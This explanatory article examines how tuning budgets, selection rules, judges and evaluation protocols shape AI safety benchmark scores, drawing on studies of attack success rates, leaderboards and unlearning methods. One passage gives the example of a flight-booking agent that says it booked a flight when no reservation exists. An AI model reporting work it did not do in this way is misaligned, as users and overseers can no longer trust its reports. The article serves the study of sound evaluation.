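# Comparing AI safety benchmark scores across developers: the effects of tuning, selection rules and evaluation protocols

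## What a safety score is and when two scores can be compared

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, most often written requests, and a rule for turning an AI model's answers into a score. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run these benchmarks before releasing a model and publish results in a system card, which describes the model's tests and safeguards. Two scores are common, and lower is better for both. The harmful-response rate is the share of items on which a judge marks the model's answer unsafe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which the judge decides that an attempt to get past the model's safeguards worked.

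Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates of this kind. Auditors, customers and regulators compare these rates across developers. Whether the model with the lower rate is actually safer depends on how the testers produced each rate. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide to benchmark testing in January 2026, it wrote in the accompanying notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

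### From one test item to a score

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, ran five safety benchmarks on 13 openly available models and then read the items on which the benchmarks' judges disagreed most. One example is a first-person request for ways to use phone calls to obtain personal details.

A safety score depends on which requests the test includes. All five benchmarks take their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI providers, but they fill those categories with different requests. Testers also decide how much of a benchmark to run. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) found published evaluations that used as few as 40, 50, 100 or 159 prompts, often with little or no record of how the researchers had picked them.

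A chat template marks where the user's words begin and end in the model's input, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions, may come before them. The tester also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each next word. Khan and Hadfield-Menell set it to 0.6 and collected one answer per item. According to Beyer and colleagues, researchers studying attacks and defences usually remove chance by always taking the most likely word, although chatbots in ordinary use do not run that way.

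Suppose the model declines to help but goes on to explain how telephone fraud works, so that people can recognise it. A judge must decide whether that answer is unsafe. The judge may be a person or a simple rule, but it is usually another language model with written grading instructions. Under the instructions of JailbreakBench, one of the five benchmarks, an answer is unsafe if it contains specific harmful details, so this one probably passes. It could well fail under HarmEval, which counts an answer as unsafe if it raises an ethical concern, or under ForbiddenQuestions, which does so if the model provides any level of answer at all. HEx-PHI grades answers from 1 to 5, so someone must also choose the cut-off; Khan and Hadfield-Menell counted 4 and above as unsafe.

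Last comes the average. Write $P_i$ for the $i$-th prompt, $R_i$ for the model's answer, and $J$ for the verdict, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. Over $n$ items,

$$\text{harmful-response rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i).$$

Weighting every item equally is itself a choice. An insult and a usable weapon design each add $1/n$ to the score. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues examined distinguish levels of severity.

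Together, these choices are called the evaluation protocol. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as "the full set of operational procedures carried out during an evaluation". The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine countries and the European Union. A score depends on both the model and the protocol, so quoting it with only the model's name leaves out part of what produced it.

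### Who compares, and what they can adjust

Safety scores are used for two kinds of comparison. Developers or their customers compare finished models, whose scores differ because the models differ or because the evaluation protocols do. Researchers compare methods, such as two ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests, or a new safeguard and an old one. These researchers build what they compare, so they must choose settings for building it as well as for evaluating it.

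A hyperparameter is a setting chosen by people or an automatic search rather than learned by the model from data. Training hyperparameters affect the model itself. For example, the learning rate controls how large a correction the model undergoes at each step of training. Run-time hyperparameters, such as temperature, affect the model's answers without changing the model.

People seldom know in advance which settings will work well, so they try several. The number of configurations they try before reporting a result is the search budget. The selection rule specifies which configuration they report and which data they use to choose it. If one team trains thirty versions of a safeguard and publishes the best result, and another trains only one, each publishes a single number, but the numbers come from different procedures. The search budget can even change which model scores higher. *Showing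 Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a follow-up to earlier work by Dodge and colleagues on language-processing models, describes a researcher who finds that a smaller model does better than a larger one after a little tuning, but would find the opposite after a lot. The same problem applies to finished models, because a tester can try several prompts and report the result from only one.

The software used to run a test has its own settings. The harness is the program that sends items to the model, collects the answers and scores them. A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control loops that lets a model work as an agent, taking many steps towards a goal. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, separates the two in its engineering guidance. It also points out that the choice between judging what the model says and checking what it did matters especially for agents. For example, a flight-booking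 agent may say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A judge that reads only the message will then reach a different verdict from one that checks the database.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Some safety tests measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Others measure propensity, the model's tendency to behave in harmful ways. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* made this distinction, calling the two kinds of test "dangerous capability evaluations" and "alignment evaluations". *PropensityBench* is an attempt to measure what a model would do if it had high-risk capabilities. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists capabilities and propensities separately.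 The capabilities include offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and the propensities include discriminatory bias and lawlessness.

Capability and propensity tests call for opposite handling. A low score on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, so they work at elicitation by using better prompts, better tools and more computing time. The Commission's chapter commits developers to state-of-the-art elicitation for this reason. A model that refuses the questions will also score low, whatever it knows, so the international network wants testers to record whether safeguards were on. Propensity tests are naturally run under conditions of ordinary use, because a tester who coaxes the model is no longer measuring its ordinary behaviour.

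In practice, a model's capability affects its safety score. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-2, a model from 2019, cannot produce a weapon design that a far stronger model might. A weak model can therefore have a low harmful-response rate because it lacks the ability to give harmful answers, especially where scoring depends on specific and convincing detail.

### Two conditions for a comparison

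*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These figures are indisputable for the patients in the trial. But a doctor wants to know about future patients, and for them the 65% is only an estimate of the estimand, the three-year survival rate in the whole population of such patients. Calling the new treatment superior requires a further judgment, because side effects and cost may matter as well as survival.

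Now suppose the researchers had compared *two*-year survival under the new treatment with *three*-year survival under the standard one. This comparison favors the new treatment because its patients have had one less year in which to die. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise but would not remove this bias.

A safety score has the same anatomy. Let $L(P)$ be the answer of model $L$ to a request $P$, let $\mathcal{D}$ be the population of requests that matter, and let $s$ be the correct verdict, the one an ideal expert would give. With one answer per request, the estimand is

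$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[s(L(P); P) = 1\big],$$

the probability of an unsafe answer to a request drawn from that population. The published score puts a few hundred items in the place of $\mathcal{D}$ and a fallible judge $J$ in the place of $s$.

Chouldechova and colleagues, who write mainly about attack success rates, give two conditions that together make a comparison of scores meaningful. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the estimands (the quantities being estimated) must be sensible to compare. They point to a well-known study that compared a rate of 0.89 for one attack method with 0.31 for another. For the higher figure, the researchers had drawn 392 answers per goal and passed the most promising one to the judge. For the lower figure, they had drawn only one answer, so the two rates measured different things, as two-year and three-year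 survival rates do. Matching estimands must also be relevant to safety. In an example from the same paper, two laboratories could both count the answers that contain the word "hibiscus" and get comparable figures that are useless for assessing safety.

The second condition is measurement validity, meaning that each score must measure its estimand. Some prompts may not test what they are meant to test. In a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering one of the set's ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy, that answering two clearly would not, and that the other seven were borderline. The judge can also make errors, and if it makes more of them on one model's style of answer than on another's, two equally safe models will get different scores.

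The scoring formula can also affect how models rank. In R-Judge, models label records of agent behaviour as safe or unsafe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that a program answering "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

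Identical protocols don't guarantee that two scores are comparable, because the same judge can be biased in favour of one model. They are also not always necessary. For capability tests, the international network advises that scoring should always be comparable, but that prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. Different prompts can then be used to estimate the same quantity, provided the testers put comparable effort into each model. Such differences seem much harder to justify when measuring a harmful-response rate under ordinary use.

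### Same number, same ranking, safer model

People who compare scores may be making any of three claims, and each needs more evidence than the one before.

The weakest is that someone else using the same model, items, code and settings would get the same number, apart from random variation. The Commission's chapter calls this reproducibility. It is worth having, but it doesn't show that the number means anything, since the hibiscus count would also be highly reproducible.

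A stronger claim is that the ranking holds, so that model A still comes out ahead of model B when a reasonable tester makes other reasonable choices. The ranking can stay the same even when the scores change, because a stricter judge may lower every model's rate without changing the order. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this by combining the prompts of each of their five benchmarks with the judging procedures of the others (they dropped one judge from the rankings because it marked nearly everything unsafe). Google's Gemma-2 was always among the three safest of the 13 models, and two models whose refusal behaviour had been removed were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine positions. These were small open models, and leading commercial ones may behave differently. Still, instability in the middle matters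 to buyers, who need the ranking more when two models are close. Rankings can also differ between benchmarks with different tasks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared three tests of agent safety and found that they put the same 18 models in different orders.

The strongest claim a comparison of scores can support is that one model is safer in use. Supporting it requires a test that resembles users' real requests and knowledge of how often users make them. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of a benchmark's items, but the requests that cause failures appear in one in 1,000 of the first model's real conversations and one in 10,000 of the second's. The first model will cause about ten times as many failures per conversation. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark failure rates with estimates of real-world prevalence and found that systems with similar scores can differ by an order of magnitude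 in the risk they imply. A better scoring tool does not solve this problem by itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) sets out checks for such a tool, including whether its scores respond to a known safety difference and stay stable across reruns, but leaves it to the team deploying a model to show that the scores are valid for that deployment.

The third claim already has regulatory consequences. Under the Commission's chapter, a developer may skip the independent outside evaluation otherwise required if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must not score higher than the reference model, by more than a negligible margin, on benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, know of no other difference that would materially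 raise the risk, and leave a wide enough safety margin for measurement error. Because the benchmarks measure capabilities, weak elicitation during testing would make the new model look safer.

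## How the number of configurations tried and the rule for choosing one change a reported score

The kind of margin for measurement error that the Commission's chapter requires is easy to get wrong when a developer has tried several configurations and reports one. The best of several results usually looks better than a typical one, partly because configurations really differ and a longer search tends to find a better one. Each result also contains some luck, and choosing the best result favors lucky ones. Most of the evidence on the size of these effects comes from research on capabilities and training speed.

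### The expected best of n tries

Suppose a developer tries $n$ configurations, drawn independently at random from some range, and reports the best. It is simplest to start with a score for which higher is better, such as the share of answers that the judge marks safe. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a single try scores $v$ or less. The best of $n$ tries scores $v$ or less only if all of them do, which has probability $F(v)^n$. Let $F(v^-)$ be the probability that a single try scores below $v$. The best try then scores exactly $v$ with probability $F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n$, and its expected value is

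$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{v} v\,\big[F(v)^n - F(v^-)^n\big].$$

*Show Your Work* (2019), by Jesse Dodge and colleagues, proposed estimating this from tries a researcher has already made, so no further training is needed. $F(v)$ becomes the share of those tries scoring $v$ or less, $F(v^-)$ becomes the share scoring below $v$, and the sum runs over the observed scores.

For example, suppose five configurations get safe-answer rates of 86%, 88%, 90%, 92% and 94%. Their average is 90%, a harmful-response rate of 10%. For a search of three tries, the formula gives:

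| Safe-answer rate $v$ | $F(v)$ | $F(v)^3$ | Probability that the best of three is $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 88% | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.152 |
| 92% | 0.8 | 0.512 | 0.296 |
| 94% | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

Multiplying each rate by its probability and adding the products gives 92.4%. A developer who tries three of these configurations and reports the best should therefore expect a harmful-response rate of about 7.6%.

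This estimate is slightly pessimistic because it allows the same configuration to come up more than once, so three draws often contain fewer than three different configurations. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* proved that the formula tends to underestimate the best result, and derived an unbiased version that counts only sets of different configurations. In the example, that version gives 93.0%. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) then found that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample, and that the original had a lower average squared error in simulations. In simulated comparisons of two text classifiers, with 15 to 30 trials of each, the unbiased version led to picking the worse classifier more often, so Dodge and colleagues recommend keeping the original.

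Plotting the expected best score against $n$ shows how a comparison depends on the search budget. In a *Show Your Work* experiment on classifying the sentiment of sentences, a simple statistical classifier had higher expected accuracy than a neural network for searches of fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network did better in longer searches. Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) compared optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training, in a similar way in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*. They trained many models in advance, repeatedly drew a few at random to imitate a short search, and recorded the best of each draw. Optimizers with more settings to tune did relatively better as the budget grew.

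### Two developers with equally safe models

Now suppose that two developers test equally safe models. Across the configurations that either might use, the measured harmful-response rate follows a bell curve with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Developer A tests one configuration, fixed in advance, and can expect to report 10%. Developer B tests 20 and reports the lowest rate. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so B can expect to report

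$$10 - 1.87 \times 3 \approx 4.4\%.$$

Much of the reduction in B's score comes from the first few tries. B could expect 6.5% from five tries, and fifty would lower that only to 3.3%. B's model is also very likely to look safer than A's. A's result is equally likely to take any place among the 21, so on average it is the lowest in only one of 21 comparisons, and B's model looks safer in the other 20.

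Would B's chosen configuration still look this good in a second test? That depends on how much of the spread is luck. Suppose the true rates of the configurations have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of about 2.24. Variances add, so the total is $4 + 5 = 9$, which is the square of the 3 points that B observed. (Noise of this size is what a 180-item benchmark would produce if each configuration got its own random draw of items.) With bell curves, the expected gain divides in the same proportions as the variance:

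$$\text{real gain} = \tfrac{4}{9} \times 5.6 \approx 2.5 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{luck} = \tfrac{5}{9} \times 5.6 \approx 3.1 \text{ points}.$$

If B tested the winning configuration again with fresh luck, the rate would average about 7.5%.

Whether the remaining 2.5 points matter to a customer depends on what B varied. If the 20 configurations were versions of a safeguard and B sells the winning one, the customer gets a safer product than a typical version. If B varied only the wording of the test prompts, the customer gets none of the gain. B has not shown in either case that its model is safer than A's, since A could have run the same search.

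### Choosing on one set of items and reporting on another

The usual way to remove the luck is to divide the items into two parts. The developer chooses a configuration using one part, the validation data, and then scores it once on the other, the held-out test data. Developer B would then report about 7.5% instead of 4.4%. B would still be 2.5 points ahead of A, because held-out data removes the luck in the selection but not the benefit of a longer search.

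In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured what happens without this separation, using their own program, Orcetra. Orcetra is an example of AutoML, software that automatically searches for a good prediction model for a table of data. It scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score. The two programs it was compared with, FLAML and AutoGluon, chose their models using training data and used the test data only once. Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, and its lead over FLAML was consistent enough to give a *p*-value of about $10^{-45}$.

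Zhang and Zhao then repeated the comparison on 143 of the datasets. This time Orcetra chose its model on validation data, an outside process enforced the time limit, and each program got an equal share of the machine. On these datasets, Orcetra's win rate fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its remaining leads over the two rivals were small enough to be due to chance. The tiny *p*-value in the earlier comparison showed only that Orcetra's advantage was consistent, which can also be true of an unfair advantage.

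Selecting on test data was a small part of the problem. Zhang and Zhao scored the same searches on 104 datasets under two selection rules. Orcetra won 37.5% of the time when it selected on test data and 32.7% when it selected on validation data. The selection rule alone accounts for this 4.8-point difference, because nothing else changed. On average, selecting on test data raised the reported accuracy by only 0.27 points. Zhang and Zhao had expected an increase of up to 1.30 points, based on the approximation $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$, where $K$ is the number of candidates and $\sigma$ is the standard error of one candidate's score.

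The approximation was too high mainly because every candidate faced the same test items. If those items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so only luck that differs between candidates can affect the choice. The same should happen when a developer runs every configuration on the same harmful requests, although randomly sampled answers and an inconsistent judge would add luck that the configurations do not share. In the example of developers A and B, the 2.24 points represent this unshared luck, so a real search on a fixed set of items may involve less than that.

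The results for language models are similar in size. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for 11 open models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four search budgets, and compared ways of reporting the outcome. When they reported the selected prompt's score on the same questions used to select it, the result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

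Those gaps partly reflect real differences between the best prompt and an average one, not just luck. The reference value is the score of a mixture of the shortlisted prompts, in which a prompt scoring 35% gets only about 5% more weight than one scoring 30%. A better comparison is with another rule from the same experiments, which picks the winner on one part of the questions, scores it on the rest, and averages over several such splits. The same-data rule gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this split rule, though some of that difference may arise because the split rule uses fewer questions to choose the winner.

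Even so, a difference of less than a point can change whether tuning appears to help. With its default prompt, the model GLM-4 scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions. At one of the search budgets, the best tuned prompt scored 25.7% on the questions used to choose it, a slight improvement. On held-out questions, prompts chosen this way averaged 24.8%, below the default prompt's score.

Selection can also inflate a score after every developer has reported honestly, because someone who picks the top entry on a leaderboard is taking the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this inflation by repeatedly resampling a benchmark's tasks and re-ranking the models. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 tasks and 173 entries, they estimated it at 0.90 points for the two leaders, which were tied at 79.2%. The top score on that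 benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points.

Xu and colleagues estimated that the top scores on 14 non-safety benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 points. They checked their method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The leader's average score differed by 2.38 points between the halves, and their correction reduced the difference to 0.73. This inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. The largest estimate, 3.86 points, came from a benchmark with only 50 tasks, about as many as in some of the safety evaluations that Beyer and colleagues criticised.

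### Unequal effort

Selection on test data had added only 4.8 points to Orcetra's win rate, so something else must account for most of the 25-point fall. Zhang and Zhao attribute the rest to computing resources. Orcetra checked the clock before starting each new candidate but never interrupted one that was running. With a nominal limit of 60 seconds, it used a median of 120, against 70 for FLAML and 62 for AutoGluon. A table that listed "60 seconds" for all three programs would have hidden this difference. Zhang and Zhao infer the role of computing resources partly by elimination, since the repeat run changed both the time limit and the way the programs shared the machine.

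Zhang and Zhao almost published another error of this kind, mistakenly crediting a new feature with improving Orcetra. Merging a later run on some of the datasets with the older results raised its overall win rate from 57.1% to 61.2%, but Orcetra's own scores had hardly changed. The machine had been busier during the later run, so the rivals, which kept closer to their time limits, had completed fewer trials and done worse. Zhang and Zhao conclude that results from different runs can be merged only if every competitor was measured again. Anyone who copies a rival's old safety score into a new table faces the same problem.

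People can also put more effort into tuning one method than another. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) examined new optimizers that their inventors said could train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer. Many of the comparisons behind those claims had used a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied training recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast, which is as large as most of the claimed improvements.

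Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. For models of up to about 500 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), they changed one setting at a time until no change improved the result. They then extrapolated the best settings to a model with 1.2 billion parameters. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. The drop from the claimed 2 times to 1.1 therefore reflects both a fairer baseline and a larger model. These figures measure how much training data a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and they don't bear directly on safety. But a new safety method can likewise appear better than an old one if its developers tune only the new method.

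Using identical settings for both optimizers would also have been unfair. Wen and colleagues found that weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters towards zero, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and about 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

*Show Your Work* gives a rule for comparing results when budgets differ. If the side with the smaller budget wins, more searching on its part would not change the result, but a win for the side with the larger budget may come from the method, the budget or both. Suppose lower scores are better, and developer A reports 4% from one preset configuration while developer B reports 5% as the best of 20. A's lead stands, apart from sampling luck. If A instead reported 10% and B 4.4%, the figures would support no conclusion about the models.

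Readers can apply this rule only if they know the budgets. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language processing conference and found that 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched. Unreported budgets can be large. The original paper on one well-known question-answering model reported no search, but the model's expected best score reached the published score only after about 55 trials, or 18 days of computing on one graphics processor.

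### Honest searches that reach opposite conclusions

Even when tuning budgets are equal, a comparison depends on the range of configurations someone chooses to search, which the expected-best formula takes as given. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* that two defensible ranges can lead to contradictory conclusions.

Cooper and colleagues began by repeating a well-known experiment that trained an image classifier with several optimizers. They varied each optimizer's learning rate but left Adam's other settings at their defaults, and the simpler optimizers did better than Adam. They then ran the search again and also varied epsilon, a small constant in Adam's formula that people often leave alone. This time Adam did about as well as the others. A researcher who had run only the first search could reasonably have concluded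 that simpler optimizers are better than Adam, which the second search does not support.

Confidence intervals did not reveal that a different search could change the conclusion, because they only show how much a result might vary if the same search were run again. Cooper and colleagues doubt that statistics could be extended to account for other searches, since researchers do not draw their search ranges from any known probability distribution. They instead used formal logic to design a form of random search that provably avoids contradictory conclusions within a fixed computing budget, though it does not guarantee that a conclusion is true.

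Careful researchers still run into this problem. Semenov and colleagues ranked the optimizer Mars above another, Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse in a study that appeared at about the same time. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is the amount of text processed at each training step. Semenov's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per step, and Wen's used at least 400,000. Each group chose an amount that suited its hardware.

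### Testing in private and publishing the best

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its scores measure user preference, not safety. The site let some developers test several variants of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to its Llama 4 release in 2025, and found none from academic laboratories in the period they studied.

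They had no access to the private scores, so they measured the possible benefit in other ways. They first submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance easily explains the difference, but a developer who could publish only the higher score would still have gained those four places. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This gap probably reflects both luck and a real difference between the versions.

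Singh and colleagues also simulated longer searches, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. The experiments on the live site are therefore better evidence, although they involved only two pairs. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard and had an interest in the outcome. The team recommended that the site publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

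A leaderboard's operator can count the submissions it receives. When a developer runs a safety benchmark on its own computers, outsiders have no record of how many variants it tried unless the developer discloses them.

### Applying this to safety scores

These experiments measured the accuracy of classifiers and language models, the quality of chatbot answers and the speed of training, not harmful-response rates. The expected-best formula still applies to safety scores, because it requires only that scores vary and that someone picks the best. However, the sizes of the effects do not transfer. The inflation was 0.27 points for accuracy on tables of data, but the spread between configurations may be much wider or narrower on a benchmark of harmful requests. Measuring that spread requires experiments that tune safety methods or vary test settings.

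Unsafe-answer rates near zero need particular care because a developer can try many configurations and publish a rate of 0% without making the model any safer. Suppose a model answers unsafely 1% of the time, and its developer runs 20 equally safe configurations on a 200-item benchmark. Each run has about a 13% chance of producing no unsafe answers. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 produces none is about 94%. Using the same items in every run would make the results more alike and lower that figure.

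In tests of dangerous capabilities, testers are meant to search for the highest score. If luck raises that score, the model looks more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. The worry is instead that too short a search can make the model look safer than it is.

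## Tuning in comparisons of safety training methods and safeguards

Some of the clearest tuning experiments on safety methods concern unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, such as hazardous biology or a person's private details, and keep the rest. Researchers give each method a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The outcome depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate, because training that is too weak leaves the knowledge in place and training that is too strong damages other abilities.

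### Two learning rates, two winners

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, introduced GEMMU, an unlearning benchmark for models that take both images and text. It covers 139 people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that the models already knew from their original training. A method trains on five images of each, and the test uses ten other images of the same things. Questions come with and without a picture, in three formats, which gives six scores for the forget set and six for the retain set. Chew and colleagues rank methods by

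$$\text{gap} = \text{average retain score} - \text{average forget score}.$$

A model that has forgotten nothing has a gap of about zero, and so does one that has forgotten everything.

Chew and colleagues first compared two unlearning methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model, using identical settings for both. KL Min pushes the model away from the correct answers on the forget set while keeping its other answers close to the original model's. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the forget examples. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min outperformed RMU by a wide margin. A researcher who tested only one of these learning rates would have seen a clear winner, with no sign that the other rate reversed the result. Yet five of the eight earlier benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed used one configuration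 for every method.

GEMMU instead tuned each method separately. For most methods it tried four learning rates, and for three of these (NPO, SCRUB and RMU) it also tried three values of a method-specific setting. It then chose the configuration with the largest gap on the training images, after taking the best of eight passes through the data for each category of concept. The test images were not used to make this choice. The table shows the resulting gaps in percentage points, calculated from the published scores, for LLaVA and a second open model, Qwen3-VL-8B.

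| Method | What it does | Gap on LLaVA (rank) | Gap on Qwen (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GADiff | Raises error on the forget set, lowers it on the retain set | 60.9 (1) | 53.6 (2) |
| IDK | Trains the model to decline questions about the forget set | 34.4 (2) | 31.4 (3) |
| KL Min | Raises error on the forget set, holds other answers steady | 34.0 (3) | 0.6 (7) |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the original model's answers on the forget set only | 31.1 (4) | 59.0 (1) |
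| RMU | Scrambles internal representations of the forget set | 17.9 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| MANU | Removes neurons tied to the forget set | 4.2 (6) | 21.6 (5) |
| LLMU | Raises error and trains unrelated answers | 1.6 (7) | 1.2 (6) |
| GA | Raises error on the forget set, with no retain set | 0.0 (8) | −0.6 (8) |
| NPO | A gentler form of GA | −0.1 (9) | −1.2 (9) |

Two of the oldest and simplest methods, GADiff and SCRUB, did best overall on GEMMU. An earlier benchmark with a shared configuration had ranked MANU above GADiff. Tuning may explain the reversal, but so may other differences between the benchmarks. GEMMU tests on new images and uses knowledge from the models' original training, whereas the earlier benchmark first taught its models invented facts.

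KL Min's fall from third place to seventh seems to result from the limits of the learning rate search. On LLaVA, its range went up to 0.00005, the value at which it had beaten RMU. On Qwen, the range stopped at 0.00002. Both searches selected the highest value available, and on Qwen the method left the model almost unchanged. A higher rate might well have worked there too. On each model, six of the eight methods with a learning rate ended up at the edge of their range, which suggests that better values may lie outside it. Separate searches removed the unfairness of a shared learning rate, but the ranking still depends on the ranges chosen, much as Cooper and colleagues found for optimizers.

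### The criterion for choosing a winner

A search also needs a definition of "best", and unlearning has at least two conflicting goals. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark about 200 fictitious authors. A small Llama model had learned facts about all of them and had to forget the facts about 20. Each method had a budget of 27 trials, although the ranges listed for some contain only 20 or 24 combinations.

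Dorna and colleagues chose each method's configuration by the harmonic mean of a forgetting score $M$ and a utility score $U$, both between 0 and 1. For the final ranking they added a privacy score $P$:

$$\text{selection score} = \frac{2}{\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{U}}, \qquad \text{final score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{M}+\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{U}}.$$

A harmonic mean is low if any of its parts is low. The privacy score is high when the model treats the forgotten text as a model never trained on it would. Dorna and colleagues kept privacy out of the tuning because calculating the score requires such a model, and a developer that already had one would have little need for unlearning.

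They also published a ranking that leaves privacy out of the final score. Both rankings use the same trained models:

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Score without privacy (rank) | Score with privacy (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.87 (1) | 0.009 (8) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 (5) | 0.52 (2) |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.49 (6) | 0.53 (1) |
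| Never trained on the forget set | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.58 |

GradDiff (listed as GADiff in GEMMU) drops from first place to last. Its forgetting score is far higher than that of a model that never saw the data, and its odd behaviour on the forgotten text reveals the unlearning. The score without privacy rewards this overshoot, so the ideal result in the bottom row would rank below six of the eight methods.

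The ranking with privacy may in turn be unfair to GradDiff, because the tuning picked the version with the best balance of forgetting and utility, which is likely to be one that overshoots. A milder version among its 20 trials might have had much better privacy and a higher final score. The criterion can therefore affect a ranking both when it selects configurations and when it scores them. Dorna and colleagues leave open which measures belong at which stage, and the answer probably depends on the purpose. Someone honouring a request to delete personal data wants a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. Overshooting seems a smaller problem for a developer removing dangerous knowledge, provided the model keeps its other abilities.

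### Tuning on the data to be forgotten

Dorna and colleagues selected configurations partly by how well the models had forgotten the forget set. In machine learning, this would normally break the rule against tuning on held-out data, because test items stand in for unseen future cases. The researchers argue that it is appropriate for unlearning on TOFU because the forget set is what the developer has to erase, so checking it repeatedly until it is gone is part of the task.

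The argument works best when the target is an exact text. Chew and colleagues accept it for a credit card number or a password, but not for a concept such as Tokyo Tower, which can appear in many different photographs. In one of their examples, a model did clearly worse on the forget images it had trained on than on new images of the same things, so a score from the training images would have exaggerated the forgetting. Dangerous knowledge is more like a concept than a password, because people can ask for it in many ways. GEMMU tunes on the forget set's training images, partly because with five images per concept there are too few to split again, but it reports results only on new images. Dorna and colleagues did something similar by testing with reworded questions.

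The argument does not cover the retain set, which is a sample of everything the model should still know. Good results on the sampled items could be luck or memorisation.

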